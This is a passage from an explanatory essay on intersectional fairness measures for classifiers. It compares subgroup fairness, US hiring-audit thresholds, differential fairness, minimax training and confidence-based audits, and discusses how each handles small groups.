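Himmelreich and colleagues add the methodological principle that a definition should apply its own idea of fairness consistently. They use it to criticize Molina and Loiseau's definition, which aims at equality but allows a small number of people to face severe discrimination. The same criticism, though they do not make it, seems to apply to subgroup fairness, which aims at equal rates but exempts the smallest groups.

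### Does the weight discourage data collection?

Another objection is about incentives. Developers who want a good fairness score may do whatever improves it, so Himmelreich and colleagues require that a fairness definition not penalise anyone merely for collecting more data about a group. They call this requirement incentive compatibility and argue that weighting by size probably violates it.

In the paper's example, a classifier is right 85% of the time overall but only 15% of the time for one group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the accuracy gap multiplied by the group's share is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. The developer then collects more data on the group, raising its share to 20%. The paper gives the new product as 0.014, but 0.7 × 0.2 is 0.14. The score therefore becomes 20 times worse, not twice as bad, which strengthens the objection.

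The example's second flaw is that it keeps overall accuracy at 85% while the badly served group grows. If accuracy doesn't change either inside or outside the group, overall accuracy falls to about 72% and the product rises to about 0.11. At any tolerance between 0.007 and 0.11, the classifier passes before the extra data collection and fails afterwards, although it treats everyone the same way it did before.

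Himmelreich and colleagues tested the effect on standard fairness datasets. They trained boosted decision trees and, for each group that made up at most 10% of the data, multiplied the group's share by its accuracy gap. They then repeated this with varying fractions of each group's records. They show results for four datasets and describe the others as similar. In Adult and a bank dataset, the product rose for every small group as they included more of its records. In a medical survey and the Titanic passenger list, it rose for nearly all small groups, at least at first.

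They also enlarged each dataset as a whole, keeping every group's share roughly the same. The product then barely changed in Adult and tended to fall in the other three datasets. The disincentive therefore applies to collecting extra data on a small group alone, not to collecting more data in general.

Much of the rise comes from the small group's larger share of the dataset. Including all of the group's records instead of a tenth of them makes its share nearly ten times as large. The product of share and gap must then rise unless the gap shrinks to about a tenth of its earlier size, and extra training data rarely help that much. The experiment also measured accuracy partly on records the models had seen in training, so it is a poor guide to how much the extra data improved the models.

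Whether this is a fault in subgroup fairness depends on whether the formula uses a group's share of the population or its share of the dataset. The definition uses the share of the population, which does not change when a developer collects more records. Himmelreich and colleagues describe the share in their experiment as a proportion of the dataset in one place and of the total population in another. The effect they found comes from using the share of the dataset.

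An auditor who knows the population share, for example from a census, can avoid the problem. Suppose the group in their example is 1% of the population, and the first sample contains 100 members and 9,900 other people. Adding 2,375 members brings the group to 20% of the sample. If the auditor still uses the population shares, the expected product remains 0.007, while the standard error of the group's accuracy falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.7.

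Kearns and colleagues' theory assumes a random sample, in which a group's share matches its population share apart from sampling error. Real datasets often differ. In the balanced subset of Adult from the 2018 experiments, for example, the expected share of young Black women is about 0.8% instead of 1.23%, because so few of them were high earners. At γ = 0.005, the largest gap allowed for them in the statistical parity form would rise from 41 points to about 60, so an audit that used such a subset to test a real system would apply the wrong limit.

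The incentive problem is therefore real when an organisation audits itself on data it gathered and weights groups by their shares of those data. It could even improve its score by deleting records of the people its classifier serves worst.

Using population shares does not remove every such incentive, because an organisation can influence who is in the population. For a lender, the relevant population may be its applicants. Suppose 10% of them belong to a minority, and the lender approves 20% of the minority and 42% of everyone else. The product is about 0.02, four times a tolerance of 0.005. If the lender's advertising or reputation then deters four in five of the minority applicants, the minority's share falls to about 2%. The product falls to 0.0047, and the lender passes without having changed its approval rules.

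Himmelreich and colleagues also object to fairness definitions that reward knowingly wrong predictions. Statistical parity does this whether or not groups are weighted by size, since a lender can equalise approval rates by rejecting people it expects to repay.

### The case for the weight

The statistical defence answers part of the criticism, since nobody could check whether a strict limit was met for a group with only a few members in the data. Roy and colleagues add that weighting by size prevents overfitting to groups as small as one person.

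But sampling error does not justify the whole concession, because in many small groups auditors can detect gaps much smaller than those the weight allows. Even a lender whose complete records left no uncertainty about how it treated past applicants could have rejected everyone in a group with a 0.5% share and still met the standard.

One moral defence of weighting by size does not depend on sampling. Suppose a city of 100,000 people must choose between two classifiers for selecting residents to investigate. Each flags 10% of residents overall.

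| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the worst-treated group | 50,000 | 500 |
| Share of that group flagged | 12% | 90% |
| Gap | 2 points | 80 points |
| Excess flags in that group | 1,000 | 400 |
| Share times gap | 0.01 | 0.004 |

Subgroup fairness favours classifier B, which flags 400 too many people in its worst-treated group, compared with 1,000 under classifier A. If every unjustified investigation does the same harm, it is hard to see why those 400 should matter more than the 1,000. Multiplying a group's share of the population by its excess flag rate also gives the chance that a randomly chosen resident belongs to the group and receives one of its excess flags. Someone who did not know which group they would belong to, and who cared only about that chance, would choose B.

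Members of the group of 500 would see it differently. Belonging to the worst-treated group raises a person's risk from 10% to 12% under classifier A, but to 90% under classifier B, where membership practically decides the outcome. People who object to discrimination usually object to this dependence on group membership, which the unweighted gap measures, as well as to the number of people harmed, which the size weight measures.

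The defence that weighting by size counts everyone equally has a weakness, because the definition depends only on the worst group. Ten minorities listed separately can each pass even when their combined excess flags far exceed the tolerance. A standard that counted everyone equally would account for the total.

Foulds and colleagues connect the weight to total utilitarianism, which judges a policy by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On that view, a gain for a large group can justify a loss for a small one. They object that total utilitarianism also approves of situations where many people are badly off. The comparison fits the trade-off between groups, but subgroup fairness limits the largest product instead of maximising a sum, so it is not a utilitarian rule.

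They conclude only that subgroup fairness does not fully express the principles of intersectional scholars and activists, and do not deny that it is a valid notion of fairness. They write that one could remove the weight, but would then lose the statistical guarantee that comes with it.

They attribute the disagreement partly to different aims. Kearns and colleagues want to stop an adversary from hiding discrimination in any of a vast number of groups. Foulds and colleagues want a more detailed picture than race or sex alone can give, and expect to check between about 4 and 32 groups. Each of these groups may well have enough data for a separate estimate, which makes it easier to do without the weight. When there are millions of groups, most will be too small for that, so some allowance for size is unavoidable.

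### Finer groups or a new gerrymander

The philosopher Youjin Kong doubts that any choice of groups can solve the problem. In *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022), Kong argues that definitions of fairness based on equal rates across intersectional groups must either keep dividing people into smaller groups without end or stop at an arbitrary point.

Kong imagines a hiring algorithm that has learned from 25 years of applications to prefer white men to Asian women. Protecting each combination of race and sex would address that bias. But the company's past records might also favour Asian men with work visas and degrees from East Coast universities over Asian men with US citizenship and degrees from West Coast universities. The less favoured men may have suffered discrimination, or the pattern may be a coincidence, so someone has to decide whether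 they too form a protected group.

If weighting by size always wrongs the smaller group, the division continues until each group is one person. Thirty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a billion combinations, many of them empty. Treating individuals equally would also no longer address racism and sexism in particular, which was the reason for dividing the groups.

If the division into smaller groups stops earlier, some groups go unprotected. Kong criticises Kearns and colleagues for stopping at groups large enough to study statistically. Oppression may be why a group barely appears in the data, and Kong considers leaving it out because of its small numbers another form of fairness gerrymandering. Limiting protection to the attributes in current law would end the division, but it would leave out people the law does not yet recognise. Protection for sexual orientation and gender identity,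 for example, is relatively recent.

The first half of the dilemma is less damaging than it looks. A family of 2³⁰ groups has a VC dimension of at most 30, so a sample of moderate size can estimate every group's product of share and gap. The developer can also avoid the regress by fixing the attributes in advance. But almost all of the billion combinations have shares far below any usable tolerance. Subgroup fairness can include them only because it barely constrains how a classifier treats them, which leads to the second half of the dilemma.

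The comparison with gerrymandering only partly fits tiny groups. In both cases, a classifier passes the check while treating some group terribly. But in Kearns and colleagues' original example, the auditor had overlooked a combination of attributes, and adding it to the family of audited groups reveals the problem. With a tiny group, the classifier can pass even when the group is already in the family. Excluding such a group is not entirely arbitrary, because no audit can establish much about five people. Still, Kong is right that sample size cannot settle who deserves protection, since it limits only what an audit can show.

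Gohar and Cheng apply Kong's argument to the size weight. They recommend involving a wider range of stakeholders in choosing fairness definitions instead of relying on computational methods alone.

Some people belong to a group that the records do not include. Kong cites the designer and scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and describes passing through airport body scanners. The operator must press a button for male or female, and the scanner flags Costanza-Chock's body as anomalous either way. If the records contain only two genders, no auditor can calculate a false alarm rate for nonbinary travellers, however the fairness definition weights groups.

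Kong also questions whether equal rates are enough for a group that is small because of past exclusion. Suppose 30 white men and three Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy, and it admits a third of each group. The new class has ten white men and one Black woman, which preserves the imbalance. Kong suggests that fairness may require admitting two or even all three of the women. If two were admitted, their admission rate would be about 30 percentage points above the overall rate. Multiplying that gap by the women's share of applicants gives 0.028, so subgroup fairness at γ = 0.005 would forbid admitting two. In a larger pool where Black women made up less than 0.5% of applicants, the same definition would permit any admission rate for them, whether it favoured them or discriminated against them.

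### The 2% cut-offs in hiring audits

Hiring audits in the United States have dealt with small groups by using a fixed cut-off instead of a gradual weight. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies apply the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, whose main test is the four-fifths rule (EEOC, 2024). If a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. Section 15 of the Guidelines calls for this assessment at least once a year for each race, sex or ethnic group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or of the employer's relevant workforce.

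New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated tools for hiring and promotion. Under rules the city adopted in 2023, the auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor may leave any category with less than 2% of the audit data out of this comparison, but must justify the omission and still report the category's number of applicants and selection rate.

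The table compares a 2% cut-off with the size weight for an employer that selects about half of all applicants. When a group is small, the overall selection rate is nearly the same as the majority's, so the two limits are roughly comparable.

| Group share | Largest shortfall allowed by γ = 0.005 | Largest shortfall under the four-fifths rule with a 2% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 10 points |
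| 5% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 2% | 25 points | 10 points |
| 1.5% | 33 points | no limit |
| 1% | no limit | no limit |

The cut-off is better for groups between 2% and 5% of the population. It applies the same standard to every group above it, as minimal justice requires. It gives no protection to groups just below it, whereas the size weight still sets a loose limit for groups as small as 1%. Neither method helps groups smaller than that.

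A cut-off also matters more when an audit covers combinations of attributes. If an ethnic group makes up 3% of applicants and half its members are women, the group is above the threshold, but its men and women are each at 1.5%. An auditor in New York could leave out both. The Guidelines avoid this exclusion only because they list sexes and ethnic groups separately, which leaves them open to the original form of fairness gerrymandering.

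A 2% threshold, like the size weight, depends on a group's share of applicants rather than its number of people. Among 1,000 applicants, 2% is 20 people, and if about half are selected, the standard error of the group's selection rate is 11 percentage points. Among 100,000 applicants, 2% is 2,000 people, and the standard error is about 1 point. An auditor for a large employer could therefore leave out groups whose treatment is easy to measure.

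An employer can influence a group's share more easily under New York's rule than under the federal one. The federal threshold is based on the group's share of the labour force, which an employer cannot reduce by discouraging applications. New York's is based on the group's share of the audit data, which falls if fewer of its members apply. Subgroup fairness has the same weakness when it uses a group's share of a dataset instead of its share of the population, but New York's requirement to publish the omitted category's figures makes the problem easier for outsiders to notice.

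The Guidelines also treat uncertainty separately from the standard itself. According to the EEOC, a difference that exceeds the four-fifths limit may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider results over a longer period, or results from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. A group with 20 applicants a year has 100 after five years, which cuts the standard error from 11 points to 5 without changing the group's allowed shortfall.

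Other provisions counter the incentives that Himmelreich and colleagues describe. A difference smaller than the four-fifths limit can still count as adverse impact if the employer's actions discouraged applicants because of their race, sex or ethnicity. An employer also gains little by not collecting data, because the agencies may infer adverse impact from the absence of required records if it employs fewer members of a group than the relevant labour market would suggest.

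These federal provisions may not last. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission is close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring and that the White House is reviewing the proposal. The description fits the Uniform Guidelines. The Trump administration is also seeking to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of private employers submit workforce demographic reports each year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Withdrawing the Guidelines would remove the four-fifths rule and the 2% threshold from federal guidance but leave in place the ban on hiring practices with an unjustified disparate impact, which Congress wrote into the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

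## What happens if every group counts equally, whatever its size?

Several fairness definitions do not weight groups by size. Some limit the ratio between the rates of the best-treated and worst-treated groups, and others minimise the error rate of the worst-served group. They all apply the same standard to a group of 500 people as to a group of 50,000. But chance has much more influence on the results, and developers can satisfy the ratio definitions by treating well-served groups worse.

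### Differential fairness

Foulds and colleagues could have kept the gap and removed the weight. They chose to limit ratios instead, because ratios connect fairness to anti-discrimination law and to the theory of privacy. Their definition, differential fairness, compares intersectional groups that specify a value for every protected attribute. For every pair of such groups, s and t, and every possible decision y, it requires

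e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[D = y | s] / Pr[D = y | t] ≤ e^ε.

Here ε measures unfairness, not sampling error as in the earlier theorems. If ε is 0, all groups have equal rates. If ε is ln 2, or about 0.69, no group is more than twice as likely as another to receive either decision.

In the earlier example, 80% of the majority and 10% of the minority receive a positive decision. The ratio is 8, so ε is ln 8, or about 2.08. Unlike the size-weighted product, ε is the same whether the minority is half of the population or 0.5%, because its formula does not include the groups' shares.

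The four-fifths rule corresponds to an ε of −ln 0.8, or about 0.223, but it covers only favourable decisions, while differential fairness also covers unfavourable ones. A lender who approves 90% of one group and 72% of another just meets the four-fifths rule. The same lender rejects 10% of the first group and 28% of the second, a ratio of 2.8, so ε is ln 2.8, or about 1.03.

Foulds and colleagues illustrate the definition with invented university admissions, using figures adapted from a medical study.

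| Admission rate | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 93.1% (81 of 87) | 86.7% (234 of 270) | 88.2% |
| Race 2 | 73.0% (192 of 263) | 68.8% (55 of 80) | 72.0% |
| Both races | 78.0% | 82.6% | |

Gender A has the higher admission rate within each race but the lower rate overall, because most of its applicants belong to race 2, which has lower admission rates. ε is 1.51 for the four intersectional groups, 0.87 for race alone and 0.23 for gender alone. The value of 1.51 comes from the gap in rejection rates between race 1, gender A (6.9%) and race 2, gender B (31.3%).

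The values for race and gender alone can never exceed the value for their combinations. A broad group's rate is a weighted average of the rates of the groups inside it, so the ratio between two broad groups cannot exceed the ratio between the two most extreme intersectional groups. The same is true of any other groups formed by merging the finest ones. With ten yes-or-no attributes, an auditor who has checked the 1,024 full combinations does not need to check the 58,024 broader groups that leave some attributes unspecified.

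The size-weighted product does not have this property. On the COMPAS data, the largest product fell from 0.066 for groups defined by sex to 0.060 for groups defined by race and sex together, while ε rose from 0.93 to 1.32. But the property also means that ε can never fall when an auditor adds an attribute. On the Adult income data, it rose from 1.03 for sex alone to 1.98 for race, sex and nationality together. Part of such a rise may reflect real disparities at the intersections, and part may be noise from smaller groups.

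### The connection to privacy

Differential fairness takes its name from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much the output of a calculation can depend on one person's data. Under differential privacy, the probability of any output may differ by a factor of at most e^ε between two databases that differ in one record. Differential fairness applies the same kind of limit to two groups instead of two databases (Islam, Keya and colleagues, *Differential Fairness*, 2023). A classifier that makes no random choices can still satisfy it, because the probabilities also reflect differences among the people in each group.

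The definition therefore limits what someone who sees only a decision can infer about a person's group. Suppose the minority in the 80% and 10% example makes up a tenth of the population. Before the decision, the odds that a person belongs to the minority are 1 to 9. After a positive decision, they fall by a factor of 8, to 1 to 72. With a small ε, the odds would barely change, so a company that received only the decisions could not use them to discriminate later.

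There is also an economic guarantee. If each decision has a non-negative value to the person who receives it, the average value in one group is at most e^ε times the average in another. Islam and colleagues warn that these guarantees apply only when the classifier's output is the final decision. A judge who sees both a risk score and the defendant can add bias that ε does not measure.

### Training for differential fairness

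Foulds and colleagues compared training with a penalty on ε to training with a penalty on the largest size-weighted product, using the Adult data as well as COMPAS. The table shows the overall results for the strictest version of each penalty.

| Dataset and penalty | Accuracy | Largest ratio between groups (e^ε) | Largest share times gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, no penalty | 83.9% | 8.3 | 0.040 |
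| Adult, size-weighted product | 83.5% | 6.3 | 0.017 |
| Adult, differential fairness | 81.1% | 5.0 | 0.003 |
| COMPAS, no penalty | 70.0% | 2.5 | 0.062 |
| COMPAS, size-weighted product | 69.0% | 2.3 | 0.017 |
| COMPAS, differential fairness | 68.6% | 1.2 | 0.015 |

The differential fairness penalty improved both measures more than the size-weighted penalty did. On Adult, this is partly because it reduced accuracy more (by 2.8 percentage points instead of 0.4). On COMPAS, the two penalties reduced accuracy by similar amounts, but only the differential fairness penalty lowered the ratio substantially. The paper does not specify whether these scores come from training data or new data, a difference that matters most for small groups.

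On Adult, one group was still five times as likely as another to receive one of the decisions. Gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly, so the penalty used each group's average predicted probability instead of its yes or no decisions. The largest ratio between these averages fell from 5.2 to 1.5. But two groups with similar average probabilities can have very different numbers of people above the cut-off for a positive decision.

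### Worst-case ratios

*Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) applies a similar idea to any performance measure. It divides the lowest value among all intersectional groups by the highest, so 1 means equality and a ratio near 0 means a large disparity. When the measure is the rate of positive decisions, the ratio equals e^(−ε), where ε is the differential fairness value calculated from positive decisions alone.

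One example is a classifier that predicts who will pass the bar exam. Its false negative rate, the share of people who passed but whom it predicted would fail, was 0.24% for Asian women and 6.5% for Black men, a ratio of 0.037. The ratio is 0.40 when comparing only white and non-white candidates, and 0.36 when comparing only men and women.

The result depends heavily on how one describes the same errors. The classifier correctly recognised 99.8% of the Asian women who passed and 93.5% of the Black men who passed, a ratio of 0.94, which is well above four-fifths.

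The ratio can also depend on a single person. The rate for Asian women corresponds to one error among 417 people. Without that error the ratio would be 0, and with a second error it would rise to 0.058. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge the problem of very small groups and suggest adding measures of statistical significance.

### Minimising the highest error rate

In *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020), Diana, Gill and colleagues look for the classifier whose highest group error rate is as low as possible, instead of comparing groups with one another. The colleagues include Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who helped to propose subgroup fairness.

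This goal never requires raising one group's error rate merely to match another's. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 30% in every group. The minimax classifier's highest group error can't exceed 30%, because otherwise the first classifier would be the better choice. Every group therefore does at least as well under the minimax classifier as under any classifier with equal error rates from the same set of available classifiers.

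The training method is a game between a Learner and a regulator. Each group starts with a weight equal to its share of the data. In every round, the Learner chooses the classifier with the lowest weighted sum of group error rates. The regulator then multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × the group's error rate in that round), where η is a step size. The final classifier is again the average over all rounds.

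Suppose one group has 990 members and an error rate of 10%, and another has 10 members and an error rate of 50%. At first, every error counts equally. With a step size of 1, the small group's weight grows by a factor of about 1.5 per round relative to the large group's. If the error rates did not change, the small group would have the larger total weight after 12 rounds. One error in the small group would then count as much as about 120 errors in the large group, so the Learner would have a strong reason to improve its predictions for those ten people.

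With K groups, the method needs ln K / (2ν²) rounds to bring the highest group error within ν of the best possible value. If ν is 1 percentage point, this is about 11,500 rounds for 10 groups and 34,500 for 1,000. The guarantee assumes that the Learner solves its weighted problem exactly. That problem is easier here than in the game for subgroup fairness because the weights are never negative, so an error never reduces the Learner's loss. In the subgroup fairness game, false positives outside the selected group can reduce the Learner's penalty.

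Minimising the highest group loss is also a form of distributionally robust training. A weighted average of group losses is the loss in a population whose mix of groups matches the weights, so the method prepares the classifier for the worst possible mix. Gohar and Cheng describe versions that replace protected attributes with other features that correlate with them.

On the COMPAS training data, Diana and colleagues compared their minimax method with one that equalises error rates, protecting groups by race and by sex at the same time. Group error rates ranged from about 29.5% to 32.5% with the minimax method and were all between 38% and 39% with the other, so every group had a higher error rate when the rates were equalised. In a test on network traffic with a quarter of the records held out, the minimax method's highest group error was 0.22% in training and 0.29% on the held-out records.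 The theoretical bound on this difference depends mainly on the size of the smallest group.

Minimax fairness can still permit harsh treatment. In the earlier example of a city's fraud checks, the classifier flagged all 100 members of the older minority, 40 of them wrongly. Flagging none of them would have been wrong for the other 60. The lowest possible error rate for the group is therefore 40%, and the minimax classifier keeps flagging everyone in it. It could also have error rates of up to 40% in every other group without raising the maximum.

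A second algorithm by Diana and colleagues addresses this by minimising overall error while limiting each group's error rate or false positive rate. In the city example, a 20% limit on false positive rates would mean flagging the older minority only a fifth of the time, which adds 16 errors on average. The limit applies to the 40 truly negative people in this group just as it does to a group of thousands. But strict limits can greatly increase overall error. On COMPAS, reducing the highest group false positive rate from 37% to 5% gave an overall error rate of 39%, not far below the 44% reached when no group had any false positives.

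### Chance in tiny groups

All these definitions require an estimate of each group's rate of positive decisions. If a group has five members in the data and none receives a positive decision, its estimated rate is zero, and the empirical ε is infinite whenever another group has a positive rate. Changing one of those five decisions to positive raises the group's rate to 20%, and ε measured against a group with a 50% rate falls from infinity to 0.92.

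A perfectly fair classifier can fail too. Suppose there are 1,024 groups of ten people, and everyone has a 50% chance of a positive decision. On average, one group will receive only negative decisions and one will receive only positive decisions. There is about an 86% chance that at least one group will receive all the same decision, which makes ε infinite.

Foulds and colleagues add a small constant to each count to avoid infinite values. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* points out that when there are many attributes, this constant largely determines the result.

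Minimax training has the same weakness. A group of five with a true error rate of 20% has a 6% chance of three or more errors. Among 100 such groups, about six would appear to have error rates of at least 60%. The regulator would shift weight towards them, although the classifier serves them no worse than the others.

The group with the lowest accuracy can be hard to identify even when the smallest groups are excluded. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) trained classifiers on four US census tasks and measured test accuracy for each combination of race and sex with at least 25 test records. When Tomar repeated ordinary training with a different random seed, which also changed the sampled records, a different group had the lowest accuracy in 58% of comparisons.

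### Fairness overfitting

Training with a fairness penalty can treat such chance differences as unfairness. Suppose a lender's classifier would approve 40% of a group in the long run, the same rate as for everyone else, but approves only one of the group's ten members in the training data. The penalty loosens the classifier's standard for the group until it approves four of the ten, which makes the rates in the training data equal. Among new applicants from the group, the approval rate may then be closer to 70%, a real disparity that the classifier did not have before.

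*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* calls this fairness overfitting and attributes it to methods that penalise every observed disparity, including minimax and distributionally robust training. One experiment used German Credit, a small lending dataset with 32 intersectional groups and about 16 training records in each. Almost none of the disparities were statistically distinguishable from chance. The paper's method mostly ignores such disparities, but the researchers also tested a version that penalised all of them.

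With a strong penalty, that version raised the log loss on new data from about 0.53 to 0.69. Log loss measures how well predicted probabilities match what happens, and lower is better. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance scores 0.69, so the penalty removed essentially all of the model's predictive value.

Finer groups also reduce the benefit of fairness training. In *Fair Without Leveling Down*, Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary training with four fairness methods for classifiers that predict whether a person is smiling in photographs from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity images. The best fairness method improved the worst-off group's rate on test data by 26 percentage points when groups were defined by one attribute, but by 3 points when they were defined by four.

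Maheshwari and colleagues attribute the decline to fewer training examples per group. That may be only part of the explanation, since CelebA has more than 200,000 images and four yes-or-no attributes make only 16 groups.

### Levelling down

A classifier can also reach equality by serving some people worse without helping anyone else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They object to losses whose only effect is to narrow the gap, such as missing more cancers in one group so that its detection rate matches another's. They accept that some losses for an advantaged group are necessary to help a disadvantaged one.

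Ratio measures of fairness can favour a classifier that does worse for every group. Maheshwari and colleagues compare two classifiers by their true positive rates, the share of truly positive people whom each labels positive. The first has a rate of 50% in the worst-off group and 60% in the best-off group. The second has rates of 65% and 95%, so both groups do better under it. Differential fairness still favours the first, because its ε for correct positive labels is 0.18, compared with 0.38 for the second. A minimax standard favours the second, because its worst-off group has a higher rate.

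The same thing happened on the CelebA test data with FairGrad, a method that repeatedly adjusts the weight of each group during training.

| Method | False positive rate, best-off group | False positive rate, worst-off group | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8% | 36% | 0.36 |
| FairGrad | 14% | 39% | 0.34 |
| Adversarial training | 7% | 32% | 0.31 |

FairGrad had a slightly better fairness score (ε) than ordinary training, even though false positive rates were higher for both the best-off and worst-off groups. The difference in ε is smaller than the variation between runs, but the increase in the best-off group's false positive rate is well outside it. Adversarial training, which makes it harder to infer protected attributes from the model's internal representation, lowered both groups' false positive rates. Overall accuracy may not reveal levelling down, because most people belong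 to neither group.

Maheshwari and colleagues propose a score that combines the worst-off group's error rate with a relative term, which is the lowest group error rate divided by the highest. Lower scores are supposed to be fairer, but the relative term equals 1 when all groups have the same error rate and falls as the rates move apart, so it rewards inequality. On CelebA, the method that looks fairest on the relative term alone has the worst ε of the five they tested. Reporting the worst-off group's error rate next to ε would show levelling down more simply.

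Tomar found a larger loss in the census tests. One method, threshold optimisation, gives each group its own cut-off so that true positive and false positive rates match across groups. On test data, it reduced both overall accuracy and the lowest accuracy of any intersectional group by 13.3 percentage points. To equalise both rates, the method must use rates achievable even for the group whose outcomes are hardest to predict, which worsens results for the other groups.

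An audit that checked race and sex separately could have recorded this as progress. In 94% of the cases where threshold optimisation narrowed a gap by race or sex, it also widened the corresponding intersectional gap or lowered the accuracy of the worst-served intersectional group. Much of that figure is due to chance, because two ordinary training runs with different seeds produced the same pattern 55% of the time. A simple accuracy requirement would also have excluded nearly all of these classifiers, since only 1.7% of the cases were within one percentage point of ordinary training's accuracy. Among those cases, the pattern was not clearly more common than chance.

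In the extreme case, a classifier gives everyone the same decision, so its ε is 0. *APFEx* (2025) reports "perfect fairness" in criminal justice predictions, with no measured gap between groups and accuracies from 0.4578 to 0.5422. The two accuracies add up to exactly 1, as they would if one version of the method labelled everyone positive and another labelled everyone negative.

Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. For example, a hospital could require a screening tool to detect at least 70% of cancers in each group. Making the tool worse for one group would then never help the tool pass. But checking a minimum still requires an estimate for each group. If a group has only five cancer patients in the data and the tool's true detection rate for that group is 80%, the tool would appear to miss the 70% minimum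 about a quarter of the time.

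## Can an audit allow for uncertainty without lowering the standard for small groups?

An audit can apply the same standard to every group and report separately how strong the evidence is for each one. Himmelreich and colleagues propose this as an alternative to weighting gaps by group size. The evidence about a group of 50 is weaker than the evidence about a group of 50,000, so someone has to decide what happens when the data cannot show whether the standard is met.

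### Presuming a model fair or unfair

Like Mittelstadt and colleagues, Himmelreich and colleagues set a minimum level of performance, c, for every group instead of requiring equal performance. If c is 0.70, for example, a model must be right about at least 70% of the people in each group.

For each group, they calculate the range

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m) / n),

where m is the model's observed accuracy for the group and n is the number of members in the data. The square root is the standard error, and 1.64 standard errors leave roughly a 5% chance of error at each end of the range.

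An optimist presumes the model is fair and rejects it only if the top of some group's range is below c. A pessimist presumes the model is unfair and certifies it only if the bottom of every group's range is above c.

Suppose a model's observed accuracy for a group is 0.60. If the group has 50 members in the data, the range for that accuracy is 0.49 to 0.71. If it has 1,000 members, the range is 0.57 to 0.63.

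| Minimum accuracy (c) | Optimist, 50 members | Optimist, 1,000 members | Pessimist, 50 members | Pessimist, 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 0.55 | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| 0.70 | pass | fail | fail | fail |

With a minimum accuracy of 0.70, the optimist accepts the model for a group of 50 but rejects it for a group of 1,000, even though the observed accuracy is the same. The decision changes at about 65 members. With a minimum of 0.55, the pessimist certifies the model only for the group of 1,000.

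Each test also yields a score, which is the highest minimum at which the model passes for every group. Himmelreich and colleagues calculated both scores for models trained on 18 standard fairness datasets. On the Adult income data, the optimist's score was 0.81, determined by a group of 4,256 white men in their fifties. The pessimist's score was 0.69, determined by a group of ten men in their sixties whose race is listed as "Other".

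The other datasets show a similar pattern. The optimist's score never came from a group with fewer than 27 members. The pessimist's score came from a group of 12 or fewer in six of the 18 datasets. In one of those six, the group was a single person and the score was −0.106, even though accuracy cannot be negative.

### Who bears the burden of proof?

Both tests satisfy minimal justice, according to Himmelreich and colleagues, because c is the same for every group and a group's share of the population plays no role. But in practice, the optimist's test again passes a model that fails a small group. If c is 0.70 and a group has ten members, the test rejects the model only if it is wrong about at least six of them.

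This leniency shrinks as the group's data grow, unlike the leniency of the size weight. With 10,000 of the group's members in the data, the optimist's margin is less than one percentage point, even if the group is only 1% of the population.

The optimist's presumption puts the burden of proof on the people the model may be harming, who rarely control the data, while the pessimist's puts it on the developer, who can usually collect more data. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest that the pessimist's test may suit uses with serious ethical risks.

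A pessimistic audit, which passes a group only when the data give strong evidence that the model's accuracy for that group is at least some threshold c, may certify nothing. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% in each of ten separate groups, the audit data include 50 members of each, and c is 70%. Each group has about a 58% chance of passing, so the chance that all ten pass is about 0.5%. Some groups are too small to pass at all. A model with a true accuracy of only 70% would have a 6% chance of being right about all eight members of a group, so even eight correct predictions out of eight are not enough to certify 70% accuracy at the 5% level.

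The formula does not reflect this limit, because its standard error is zero whenever a model is right about everyone in a group or wrong about everyone. A model that is right about the only member of a group would therefore pass both tests at any minimum below 100%.

Testing more groups makes the optimist more likely to reject an acceptable model. If a model exactly meets the minimum in each of 100 separate groups, an optimist who tests each group at the 5% level has about a 99% chance of rejecting it. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest a Bonferroni correction for separate groups but leave overlapping groups to future work. The pessimist needs no correction when certifying the model as a whole, because a model that fails one group can be certified only if that group's test wrongly passes it.

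The optimist's test can also discourage data collection. If a model's true accuracy for a group is 60% and the minimum is 70%, a developer with 50 records from the group will often pass, while one with 1,000 will almost certainly fail. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect as they had for the size-weighted product, by retraining each model with growing fractions of one group's records, this time using the group that determined the score.

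Both scores tended to rise when the models had more data on the group, which suggests that gains in accuracy outweighed the narrower range. However, the accuracy figures again included training records, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the models would be for new people. A developer who expects no gain in accuracy still has a reason not to examine the group more closely.

### Bounds that hold for many groups at once

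An auditor may want to certify groups one by one, even if they overlap. Cherian and Candès give each group a confidence bound so that all the bounds are correct at once with a chosen probability. Their method uses the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly sampling from the audit data.

The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the audit records, with replacement. For every group, the auditor calculates how far the disparity in the new sample is from the original one, rescales the difference according to the group's size, and notes the largest result across all groups. After several hundred repetitions, the auditor takes the 95th percentile of these largest results as the critical value, t, for 95% confidence bounds. Unlike a Bonferroni correction, this method accounts for the overlap between groups.

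With the rescaling described earlier, the margin for a group with share α is

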